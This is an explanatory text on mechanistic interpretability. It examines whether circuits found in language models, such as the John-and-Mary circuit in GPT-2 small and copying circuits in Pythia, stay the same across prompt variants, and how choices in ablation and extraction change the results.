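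When an S-shaped response curve moves sideways without changing shape, the shift corresponds to a change in a straight line's intercept. If the log-odds of the behaviour are τ + λv, the midpoint is at −τ/λ, so changing τ alone moves the curve without changing its steepness. Pinto found that a sideways shift fitted better than a vertical rescaling in all five comparisons, although the shape had also changed in three of them. When responses aren't close to linear, researchers should therefore compare whole curves and stay below the strengths at which the output becomes incoherent.

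Activations can also be hard to compare because their units may differ. According to *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026), a network's representations may be determined only up to an invertible linear transformation, so another network could produce the same outputs with stretched or rotated activations. Two sets of prompts in one model share the same coordinates, but activations may be longer on one set, so that adding the same vector changes them by a smaller proportion. In Pinto's models, activations in the agent setting were 0.86 to 0.91 times as long as in chat. This difference can't explain the moving midpoints, because it would have shifted them all in the same direction, but he needed the measurement to rule it out.

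Standardising v separately on each set can create a metric failure or hide one. For example, the slope might be 1.2 on both sets, while harmful and harmless requests are one unit apart on A and half a unit apart on B. Rescaling each set so that this distance is 1 would then change the slope on B to 0.6. It is better to fix the unit on A, keep it for B, and repeat the analysis with strength measured as a fraction of the activation's length. If the two versions disagree, the claim of equal slopes holds for only one choice of unit.

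Finally, psychologists fit a single model to all the groups and can measure how much worse it fits with each added constraint. The protocol has no shared likelihood, because transfer, patching and slopes are separate experiments, each with its own margin. One could fit a single regression to the outputs from both sets and test whether it needs separate slopes and intercepts, but this would leave out the configural level. Requiring a circuit to pass every test doesn't make a false pass more likely, because a circuit that differs at some level must still pass the test for that level. It does make a circuit that is the same in both sets more likely to fail. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of passing such a circuit, it will pass all three only 51% of the time.

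### What intervention adds

Despite these strains, interpretability researchers have a large advantage because they can set the variable. In the three-item anxiety questionnaire, we couldn't tell from item 3 alone whether group B was more anxious or answered differently, because nobody could observe anxiety or hold it fixed. A researcher who sets v to 0 on both sets of prompts knows that any remaining difference in the output isn't due to v. One output is enough, without anchor items or the assumption that most items work the same way. Even the uniform bias that passes every invariance test on a questionnaire would show up as a difference in intercepts.

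These tests depend on the intervention changing only v. Researchers can partly check this with unedited prompts. If the line on A is y = −0.5 + 1.2v, then unedited prompts with a natural v of 1 should have an average output of about 0.7. If the average is 1.5 instead, there are at least two possible explanations. The edit may have failed to change everything that normally changes with v, or naturally harmful requests may differ from harmless ones in some other way that also leads to refusal. Either way, the line describes the effect of the edit, and we shouldn't yet use it to describe what normally makes the model refuse.

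## What happens to the best-studied circuit when the prompts change?

Nobody has run this whole protocol on a circuit, but several groups have done parts of it in experiments on the John-and-Mary circuit in GPT-2 small. One group rewrote the prompts so that the circuit's supposed algorithm should fail, and found that the model still used the same heads and nearly the same edges. Another traced the circuit separately on each of thousands of prompts and found that it differs depending on which name comes first. The two results are compatible because the first is about components and the second is largely about the signals that pass between them.

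### What the 26 heads do

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads into seven groups. "Head 9.6" means head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | Record that the word before was "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | Attend back to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
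| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | Signal the same repetition, using the previous token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final "to" | Turn the name movers' attention away from John |
| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final "to" | Copy the name they attend to |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | The final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
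| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | The final "to" | Take over if the name movers are disabled |

Some of these labels have better support than others. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through a name mover's weights, that name was among the five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But only four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers in normal operation. Two others attend equally to both names, and the remaining two attend mainly to John.

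The S-inhibition heads matter most when the prompts change. They pass on two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about the position where that name first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences:

| Position signal | Name signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | A random name | 2.45 |
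| Reversed | Original | −0.99 |
| Reversed | Reversed | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model now prefers "John". Let P be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and let T be the same for the name signal, with 0 for a random name. The results then roughly fit

logit difference = 2.31P + 0.99T

so position has more than twice the weight of the name itself. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the main signal as an instruction not to attend to the first name, or not to attend to the second. It therefore has to change whenever the two names swap places, even though the three-step algorithm makes no mention of their order.

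### Repeating the other name

The algorithm discards the name that occurs twice, so it gives no answer when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues tested this case on the full GPT-2 small model by adding a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day". The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23% of cases. When the middle sentence mentioned John instead, the model preferred "John" in only 0.4% of cases, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the drop. But even with both names repeated, the model still preferred "Mary" about three times out of four, which the algorithm can't explain.

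Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the circuit itself on prompts of this kind:

| Prompts | "John" occurs | "Mary" occurs | The algorithm's answer | Faithfulness of the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Twice | Once | Mary | 0.895 |
| First variant | Twice | Twice | None | 1.285 |
| Second variant | Twice | Three times | None | 2.586 |

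In the last column, the circuit favours the right name more and more strongly compared with the full model. This makes it a worse explanation of the model, because a circuit should account for what the model does, including how weak its preference is. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 1 on some prompt, which makes Mary about 3 times as probable as John. With a faithfulness of 2.586, and no preference in the fully ablated model, the circuit would make Mary about 13 times as probable. As with other scores above 1, the likely reason is that the ablation removed something that works against the right answer.

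Nainani and colleagues call the cause "S2 hacking", after the usual abbreviation for the second mention of the subject, here the second "John". It works like this:

1. In the full model, duplicate token head 3.0 runs at every position. It can signal a repetition at the second "John" and also at the second "Mary".
2. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 also run at both positions, and provide a second route for the same information.
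3. At the final "to", S-inhibition head 8.6 can receive information about both repetitions. Wang and colleagues had already noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John" on such prompts. The model therefore has evidence against both names.
4. The circuit includes heads only at particular positions. The test keeps the outputs of 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9 at the second "John" and replaces their outputs at the second "Mary" with averages.
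5. Head 8.6 now receives a repetition signal only for John, and the name movers turn to Mary with less opposition than in the full model.

The ablation has removed every path except the one that leads to the right answer. To set up the test, a researcher also has to mark which word is the second "John". This decides in advance which repetition counts, which the full model has to compute from the prompt. So the circuit succeeds on these prompts partly because of how the researcher set up the test.

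A milder version of the problem exists even on the original templates. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The 26-head circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of its errors. On the other errors, the circuit chose the right name. Its average faithfulness was still 0.956 because errors are rare. The score also depends on the ablation, and fell to 0.644 when they replaced activations with values from other prompts instead of averages.

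Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the missing parts. Adding 63 head-position pairs raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced on fresh prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads carry information about the object that John is giving away, although no step of the three-step algorithm depends on what the object is. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, the circuit returned to the right name when these heads received information about "snack" instead of the original object, such as "bone".

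### Does the circuit generalise "surprisingly well"?

Nainani and colleagues also searched for a new circuit on each variant, and these results support the opposite conclusion. Both new circuits contain all 26 heads of the original. The original circuit has 110 edges and the new ones have 120 and 130, so the original edges make up 92% and 85% of them. The main additions are inputs from the repeated "Mary", which push against the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit "generalizes surprisingly well".

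This is a fair description of the heads. If GPT-2 small had switched to different machinery once the simple algorithm stopped working, a new search should have found different heads, and it didn't. But the description fits the original circuit poorly as an explanation, because that circuit overstates the model's preference by a factor of 2.6 on the second variant. The ten missing edges carry the information that makes these prompts hard, despite the high Jaccard overlap of 0.92.

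The new circuits are not very faithful either. They score 0.765 and 0.778, below both the original circuit's 0.895 on its own prompts and the 0.85 that Hanna and colleagues aim for. They therefore leave about a quarter of the model's preference on the variants unexplained, some of which could come from heads outside the 26.

The overlap that Nainani and colleagues found is good evidence that the familiar heads still matter on the variants, but it doesn't show that they are the only route to the answer. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained a search procedure to find one circuit for the John-and-Mary task and then another that avoided the edges of the first. Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other edges set to zero, yet the two shared only 96 of 2,351 edges (4.1%). Choosing the right name is an easier standard than matching the model's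 logit difference, but the result still shows that searches on the same task can find mostly different edges.

### Tracing one prompt at a time

If GPT-2 small used one set of signals when John comes first and another when Mary does, a circuit averaged over many prompts would not show the difference. Nainani and colleagues had already found a hint of this in the variants, where head 2.2 makes the order of the names matter.

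Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid averaging with a method called ACC++, which traces a circuit from a single run on a single prompt. It explains why each attention head attends where it does. Before normalisation, a head's score for attending from token d to token s is

score = x_d · Ωx_s = Σ σₖ (x_d · uₖ)(vₖ · x_s), summed over k

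Here x_d and x_s are the two tokens' vectors in the residual stream, and Ω is a matrix fixed by the head's weights. The right-hand side comes from the singular value decomposition of Ω, which breaks the matrix into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ, each pair with a strength σₖ. Each pair acts as a channel that raises the score if the first token's vector points along uₖ and the second's along vₖ.

Since each vector in the stream is a sum of what earlier components wrote there, the score can be divided up further, into the contribution of each component through each channel. ACC++ uses this as follows:

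1. Start with the components that directly affect the logit of the right answer.
2. For each attention head among them, take a pair of tokens with a high attention weight. List every combination of an earlier component and a channel as a candidate signal.
3. Estimate how much each candidate adds to the attention weight after normalisation. Remove the candidates from the calculation, largest first, until the weight drops below a threshold. For this task, the threshold is 2.5 times what the weight would be if the head spread its attention evenly.
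4. Keep the removed candidates as the edges of the circuit, and repeat the procedure for the heads that produced them.

The method needs no corrupted prompts or averages, so it can't produce S2 hacking the way ablating the rest of the model does. But it doesn't trace what caused an MLP block to write a signal, and its threshold is a rule of thumb. Franco and colleagues also traced only the prompts the model got right, so their traces can't explain the errors that Zhang and colleagues studied.

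### Name order in one model, wording in another

Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts, 100 for each of Wang and colleagues' 15 templates in each of the two possible name orders. They measured how much each pair of circuits overlapped, counting an edge as shared only if it used the same channel, and grouped similar circuits.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two distinct groups based on which name came first, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many small groups based on the prompts' wording, with little sign of a split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, neither factor explained the groups well. Although the three models perform the same task, a researcher testing whether the circuit generalises would have to vary different things in each.

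Circuits that fall into separate groups can still implement the same algorithm. In Pythia, Franco and colleagues compared a prompt about two people "working at the store" with one about two people "commuting to the station". The circuits were very similar, but in the second one head 4.5 was active at an additional place, probably because the prompt contains the word "to" twice and the model has to work out which "to" introduces the recipient. The components can also differ from those in GPT-2. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that, in a Pythia model of about a billion parameters, disabling the heads that look like name movers improved performance by 7 percentage points, while disabling the previous token heads reduced it by 82 points.

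The split in GPT-2 small looks more substantial. Franco and colleagues chose the most typical circuit from each group and compared the signals arriving at each head. Head 5.9 received almost the same signals in both. Name mover 9.9 copied the right name in both circuits, but the signals it received at the final "to" pointed in partly opposite directions (their similarity was negative).

A language model wrote short descriptions of these signals. In the circuit for prompts where the subject comes first (Jack and Kelly go to the garden, and Jack gives a basketball to someone), four heads mark "Kelly" as the "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes a matching feature at the final "to", and this match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". In the circuit for prompts where the subject comes second (Justin and Daniel are working at a house, and Daniel gives a snack to someone), the right answer,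 "Justin", is the first item, and head 9.9 relies on looser cues about parallel structure.

These descriptions are only suggestive. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small had a description that a judging model could match to the right contexts more often than to random ones. The comparison also uses just one typical prompt from each group, and the two prompts differ in both wording and name order. Name order probably explains the difference, since wording hardly affected the groups in GPT-2 small, but a pair of prompts that differed only in name order would be better evidence.

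### Two mechanisms, or one signal with two values?

Franco and colleagues interpret the result as two different upstream mechanisms feeding the same head. A simpler possibility is that a single signal marks which of two positions head 9.9 should avoid. That signal should reverse when the names swap places, so there would be one mechanism in which a variable takes opposite values.

Wang and colleagues' patching experiment supports this reading. To reverse the position signal, they took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order and copied them into the original sentence. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99. The later heads therefore responded to a signal from the other name order, in the direction the single-variable account predicts. If the two orders used unrelated codes, the copied signal should have had little effect or an erratic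 one.

But the simpler account doesn't explain everything. Head 9.9 compares a signal at the final "to" with a signal at the name. If "first item" and "second item" were exact opposites, both signals should reverse, but the signals at the name had a similarity close to zero. Perhaps GPT-2 small marks first and second items in unrelated ways, or perhaps the position signals do reverse, but features shared by the two names cancel them out when all the signals are added together. Franco and colleagues found one such feature, for proper nouns, in both circuits.

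Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of this circuit lists as confirmed that both name orders activate the same circuit, which is mostly right at the level of heads. It also rates the circuit's invariance as only partial, on the grounds that nobody has compared the circuit across formal text, dialogue and code, but the signals differ even within the original templates.

### The same task in four languages

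Franco and colleagues also translated the task into Spanish, French and Portuguese, and traced 800 prompts in mGPT, a multilingual model. Most of the same heads and MLP blocks were active in all four languages, which agrees with earlier work on other models, but the signals were less uniform. The circuits separated first by name order and then, within each order, by language, though Spanish and Portuguese mixed more than the rest. In Gemma-2 2B, the circuits separated by language but not by name order.

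Circuits tended to differ more between languages that are further apart. For each of the six pairs of languages, Franco and colleagues compared the average distance between matched circuits with two measures of how far apart the languages are. In mGPT, the correlation was 0.83 with differences in syntax and 0.88 with distance on the language family tree. In Gemma, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.84.

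Franco and colleagues call these results suggestive because there are so few language pairs. The choice of languages is another reason for caution. Spanish, French and Portuguese are Romance languages and English is not, so three of the six pairs are close relatives and the other three all include English. If English circuits differ from the others for any reason, that alone could produce a high correlation. A stronger test would need several language families, with more than one language from each.

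### Which levels of sameness hold

The results give different verdicts at different levels, and for different changes to the prompt:

| Level | Other name repeated (GPT-2 small) | Name order reversed (GPT-2 small) | Language changed (mGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components | Same 26 heads | Mostly the same | Mostly the same |
| Edges | All 110, plus 10 or 20 more | Partly different | Partly different |
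| Signals | An added signal against the right name | Reversed at head 9.9, stable at head 5.9 | Partly specific to each language |
| Roles | Largely the same | Head 9.9 still copies the name | Not established |
| Algorithm | Fails as stated | Same answer, but position matters | Not established |

The three-step algorithm is the part of the explanation that people usually remember, but it is also the least secure. It gives the right answer on the original templates, but GPT-2 small doesn't simply discard repeated names. A graded rule, in which each repetition of a name counts against it by some amount, would fit better. This would explain why a second "Mary" reduced the logit difference to 1.23 without removing the preference for her, and why a third "John" raised the difference slightly, from 3.55 to 3.64. The graded rule is still a conjecture that fits a few averages, and it leaves out the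 effect of the object.

None of these experiments tests metric or scalar invariance. The closest equivalent to a loading is the coefficient of 2.31 for the position signal, which Wang and colleagues estimated from both name orders together. Estimating it separately for each order would take little compute in a model this small. If the two values matched, the single-variable account would be much more convincing.

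## If two circuits look different, are the mechanisms different?

In GPT-2 small, the same heads can carry different signals when two names swap places, so matching components don't guarantee a matching computation. It is also a mistake to conclude that a model has two mechanisms just because two circuits have different edges. For example, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed, varied only how common the words in the prompt were, and obtained circuits that looked specialised for rare or common words. Most of the specialisation disappeared when they tested the circuits on each other's prompts. They call this misleading appearance "phantom specialization".

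### A copying task with rare and common words

Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target, because the target followed the same five words earlier. The words' meanings don't help, and the rule is the same for every word, so the task doesn't require a separate mechanism for rare words.

The models come from the Pythia family, whose training text is public. Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in that text and defined four frequency bands, from "low" (about 2 occurrences per million tokens) to "very high" (about 100). Each band contains 703 lowercase words, matched for length so that the rare words aren't also longer. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from the same band. A fifth condition, the control, draws words from all four bands in proportion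 to how often they occur in the training text.

They ran ACDC on five models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model and condition, they generated three independent datasets and extracted a circuit from each, giving 75 circuits (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 datasets). Like Sun and Toneva's siblings, the repeated extractions show how much two circuits differ when the band is the same. The four larger models complete at least 92.9% of the prompts correctly in every band. The smallest completes only 30% to 67% correctly, so its results are harder to interpret.

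### The case for separate mechanisms

In all five models, circuits from the same word-frequency band overlap more than circuits from different bands. The difference in Jaccard overlap ranges from 0.013 to 0.032, and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero in each model. So word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects.

However, the effect is small compared with the noise. In the largest model, the average overlap is 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Its circuits have about 2,300 edges each, so two circuits from the same band share roughly 1,270 edges and two from different bands share roughly 1,220. Repeating the extraction within a band replaces about 1,000 edges, and changing the band replaces only about 50 more.

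Transfer between the bands is also lopsided. In the largest model, circuits from the two lower bands complete 92.1% of the prompts from the two higher bands, but circuits from the higher bands complete only 71.7% of the prompts from the lower ones. This looks like evidence that the model needs something extra for rare words.

These two percentages come from different prompts, though, and prompts with rare words are harder. If we compare circuits on the same prompts instead, the picture changes:

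| Test prompts (largest model) | Circuits from the same band | Circuits from the other pair of bands |
|---|---|---|
| Two lower bands | 82.9% | 71.7% |
| Two higher bands | 90.7% | 92.1% |

About 8 of the 20 points of asymmetry reflect the difficulty of the prompts. Most of the rest is an 11-point shortfall when circuits for common words are applied to rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size. The low-band circuits in this model average 2,567 edges and the very-high-band circuits 2,024, and the larger circuits contain most of what the smaller ones use. A circuit extracted only from common words would therefore give an incomplete account of how the model copies rare ones, but the difference in size would not make the larger circuit a second mechanism.

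### Do the extra edges help only their own band?

If the edges outside the shared part of a circuit were specialised, they should help mainly with the band they came from. Bayat Makou and colleagues test this with a measure called transfer efficiency. They start from the universal core, which contains only the edges found in all five conditions, add further edges from one band's circuit, and record how much accuracy rises:

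transfer efficiency = average rise on the other conditions / rise on the circuit's own condition

In the largest model, the universal core alone completes 12.4% of the prompts. The added edges raise this by 75.6 percentage points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, so transfer efficiency is 73.3/75.6 ≈ 0.97. A transfer efficiency near 0 would have indicated specialised edges, and a value of 1 would mean that the edges help every condition equally. Adding the same number of random edges raises accuracy by only 1 point.

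| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.795 | 0.763 | 81% |
| 160 million | 0.589 | 0.557 | 93% |
| 410 million | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% |
| 1 billion | 0.478 | 0.465 | 94% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.385 | 0.366 | 97% |

The largest model has the least overlap between circuits but the highest transfer efficiency, so a researcher who looked only at overlap would conclude that its circuits are the most specialised, even though they transfer best.

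This test may not isolate the edges unique to one condition. The study describes the added edges as those found in one condition only, but in all five models the reported rise equals the whole difference between the core and the full circuit. This suggests that the test added every edge outside the core, including those shared by two, three or four conditions. If so, transfer efficiency shows that whole circuits transfer, but gives little evidence about the edges unique to a band. It is also an average, so the 11-point shortfall can be offset by cases where a circuit does better on other bands' prompts than the circuits extracted from those prompts.

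Only 1% to 2% of the unique edges appear in all three extractions from their condition, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges in the universal core. If the model needed an edge for rare words, ACDC should find it in nearly every extraction on rare words. The circuit also works almost as well without the unique edges. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the edges shared by at least three of the five conditions, these recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters.

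The surviving edges are the ones we would expect from earlier work on copying. Previous-token heads and the induction heads that use their output are concentrated in the universal core. The unstable edges come disproportionately from heads that attend to the start of the text or spread their attention widely. These heads can greatly affect performance, but they affect it in every band.

### Keeping components or keeping connections

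All these accuracies depend on which connections the researchers leave intact. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and the circuit includes only the edge from A to B. An edge-level evaluation keeps that connection and replaces what C and D receive from A. A source-level evaluation keeps everything A sends, because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. The accuracy it measures therefore includes the effect of connections that the search rejected.

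In the largest model, the universal core completes 12.4% of prompts at the edge level and 97.4% at the source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In the smallest model, it completes 29.5% and 51.3%. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most circuit studies evaluate whole components, and they recommend edge-level scores as the main measure.

A source-level score can't support a claim about particular edges, but it can support one about components. The 97.4% score means that the components in the core, with all their outgoing connections, are nearly sufficient for every band. This is some of the best evidence in the study that rare and common words share a mechanism at the level of components.

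### Could these tests have found a second mechanism?

A failure to find specialisation means little unless the tests could have found it. Bayat Makou and colleagues address this in several ways, of which patching across bands is the least convincing. They copied the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, and checked whether the model then produced the first prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between same-band and cross-band pairs.

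However, these figures come from the layer where patching worked best, which was near the end in most of the models (layer 21 of 24 in the largest). By then the stream at the final position probably contains the answer. Copying it shows that the model represents the answer in a compatible way for rare and common words, but the model could still compute that answer differently in the two cases.

For the more useful positive control, they trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token selects one of two rules. One rule requires copying a word from the prompt, and the other requires ignoring the prompt and recalling an answer memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not recall, and disabling the MLP blocks did the reverse, so the two rules relied on different components.

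On those six models, the same procedure gave a very different result from the one for rare and common words. Overlap was 0.789 between repeated extractions for one rule and 0.211 between rules, and transfer efficiency between rules was −0.06. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when one runs mainly through attention and the other through MLP blocks. It is less clear whether they can detect two that share most of their components. The seventh model might have helped answer this, because its recall also used attention, but it failed the entry check and was not put through the procedure.

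We also need to check that not just any circuit would pass the transfer test. The study does this with a second task, subject-verb agreement, in which the model has to continue "The curtains near the scaffold" with "are" and not "is". Copying circuits completed at most 7% of these prompts in the four larger models, and agreement circuits completed none of the copying prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the frequency experiment on the agreement task, with another 75 circuits. Transfer efficiency between the three bands they could match for word length was 94% to 99%, and the edges shared by most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band, and the low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger. The agreement circuits therefore showed little apparent specialisation by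 frequency to begin with, though the results still support the broader point that circuits can differ in structure and do the same job.

### How much specialisation could remain?

On the copying task, circuits did better on their own condition by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, and the difference was statistically significant in all five models. The design had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model.

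Bayat Makou and colleagues regard this as an artefact of the ablation, which replaced activations with values from corrupted prompts. When they used zeros instead, the advantage vanished. But zeros also reduced accuracy to below 0.5% in the three largest models, so an advantage could hardly have appeared there. When they used average activations, the advantage was no longer significant, yet in those three models it was larger than before, at 4.8 to 6.9 points. As we saw with equivalence tests, a non-significant difference can mean that the data are too noisy.

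A better argument is that the advantage is small, even if it is real. Based on the reported variation across the 15 comparisons for each model, a rough 90% interval for the original advantage stays below 5 points. This interval is somewhat too narrow because the comparisons share circuits and datasets. Still, a researcher who had decided beforehand that 5 points didn't matter could reasonably call the circuits equivalent on average under that ablation. The 11-point shortfall means they couldn't call the circuits equivalent if they needed every circuit to work on every band.

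The tests also provide little information about the signals inside a component. ACDC keeps or removes each edge for all positions in the prompt at once, so two bands would look alike if they used the same edge at different positions or to carry different information. A separate check found only slight differences in position, but nobody has tested the signals as Franco and colleagues did for name order.

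### Why one mechanism can produce many circuits

ACDC removes edges one at a time. If two edges carry nearly the same information, the model can lose either one but not both. ACDC removes whichever it considers first, and the other then becomes necessary. A small change in the prompts can reverse which edge is removed. Bayat Makou and colleagues found support for this when they ranked the edges with a different method, EAP-IG. Most of the edges unique to one condition, 59% to 84% depending on the model, ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. Most edges in the universal core ranked well above the cutoff.

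Noise in the estimates can also make circuits look different. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as an average over a population of prompts, which researchers estimate from a sample. They calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual John-and-Mary prompts and found that it varies a lot between prompts. Faster methods such as EAP-IG add errors of their own, and because each edge is finally either kept or dropped, a tiny difference in its estimate can change the circuit.

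For example, suppose an edge has an average effect of 0.010, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, and a search keeps edges with an estimated effect above 0.008. With 100 prompts, the standard error is 0.005, so the search will keep the edge about 66% of the time. If two searches use independent samples, one will keep the edge and the other will drop it about 45% of the time (2 × 0.66 × 0.34), even though the model and task are the same. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error falls to 0.001, and the two results will differ only about 4% of the time.

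But more data would not produce a unique circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of this network computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single part could have several valid interpretations. They also found more than one answer when they started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. Both algorithms they tried passed the interchange tests perfectly, each in more than one place.

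If two incompatible algorithms can both fit one network perfectly, then different circuits are weaker evidence of different mechanisms, and a shared circuit that passes every transfer test may not be the only correct description of what the model does. We can't enumerate the alternatives in larger models, but Chen and colleagues' two almost entirely different John-and-Mary circuits suggest that there are many.

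Not all variation between prompts is noise, however. In the John-and-Mary circuits, some of it follows the order of the names.

### How the researcher's choices change the answer

Even after two circuits are extracted, their measured overlap depends on how we count. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights had to be zero, and listed the ten most important attention heads in each. The lists had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.666, which would normally be taken as strong evidence of a shared circuit.

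The overlap came almost entirely from a tie-breaking rule. Each model has 1,024 heads, and many had the same score. The program broke ties by taking the lowest-numbered head, so it tended to put the same heads on both lists. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, with the circuits and scores unchanged.

They also grouped the connections by layer, by the types of component they join, and by whether those components also appear in the circuits for simpler proofs. The overlap between the two models' ten strongest groups was 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected from a random baseline that took the scores into account. The models were trained differently, so by Trott's argument we should expect low overlap between numbered heads even if the algorithm is identical. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the two models reason differently.

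Whether two circuits look different also depends on the kind of graph extracted. Sheng and Fu extracted three kinds from the same models. The smallest, the core circuit, contains only MLP neurons and the outputs of attention heads. A broader graph adds the parts that determine where each head attends and what it reads. A third includes as many of the highest-ranked components as are needed to bring the error below a set limit. If two models differed only in what determines where their heads attend, the difference could appear in the second graph but not the first. Sheng and Fu therefore compare graphs only with others of the same kind, and recommend that papers report the kind of graph, the tie-breaking rule and a random baseline.

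*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied many more choices at once. It tested GPT-2 small on the John-and-Mary task with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations, including different ablations, performance measures and thresholds. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit. Half of all pairs of circuits shared at most 4% of their edges. The two most common descriptions of the circuits also contradicted each other, one placing the behaviour mainly in early layers and the other in late layers.

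Part of the disagreement comes from circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Nearly a fifth of the pairs combined the smallest size with the largest, and such pairs can't have a Jaccard overlap above 0.001. But when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and described them only by their main layers, the descriptions still differed for 27% of pairs.

Mahale also argues that these circuits are not many versions of one mechanism, because they don't succeed and fail on the same prompts. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. But kappa can be low even for circuits that nearly always give the same answer, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict phantom specialization. If two circuits are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, and kappa is exactly 0. The largest circuits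 in the study were close to this case, with 95% accuracy, 92% agreement and a kappa below 0.05. By contrast, a third of the circuits had only ten edges and did little better than guessing, so they are hardly competing explanations of how the model does the task.

The disagreement is about when circuits are interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that circuits from different bands are about equally accurate. But they also report a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.27 between these circuits, so the circuits often fail on different prompts. This matters if we want a circuit to explain the model's errors as well as its successes. Two circuits that make different errors can't both reproduce the model's errors, and Zhang and colleagues found that the original John-and-Mary circuit mostly fails to reproduce them. Equal accuracy is good evidence that two circuits contain enough of the same mechanism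 to do the task, but it isn't evidence that either describes the mechanism completely.

### What a change in the circuit can still tell us

Structural differences can still help predict how well a model generalises. Sun reported in 2025 that a model's circuit stability, meaning how consistently it uses the same circuitry across variants of a task, predicts how well it handles longer problems and new structures and combinations. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this result but note that Sun didn't test whether the unstable circuits differ in function. The Circuit Shift Score, presented at CVPR in 2026, also uses changes in a model's circuit to predict generalisation. Such measures could be useful when the new inputs are unlabelled, because methods such as ACDC compare a circuit with the model's own predictions and don't need the correct answers.

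A circuit can predict failure in this way without containing a new mechanism. For the largest Pythia model, ACDC removed edges whose effect was below about 0.00063. An edge might have an effect of 0.00065 on familiar inputs and 0.00061 on new ones. ACDC would remove it from the circuit for the new inputs, although its effect had fallen by only 6%. If many edges weaken slightly on the new inputs, the circuit may change a lot and the model may make more errors, even though it still uses the same mechanism. In measurement invariance terms, this would be a change in the slopes but not in the configuration.

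Rare words may be a mild case of this. In all five Pythia models, the prediction settles 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61% to 72% for common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this delay in the full models, so it isn't an artefact of extracting circuits. They don't know its cause. The larger circuits for rare words could result from the same extra difficulty, in which case their size reflects a real property of the model even if their individual edges don't.

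Anyone who uses circuits to make predictions should check that the predictions hold within a single model. Across all the Pythia circuits, the share of edges that belong to the universal core has a correlation of 0.96 with the circuit's size relative to the model. Within individual models, the average correlation is 0.01, so the 0.96 mostly reflects differences between the five models. A measure of circuit change could show a similarly high correlation for the same reason.

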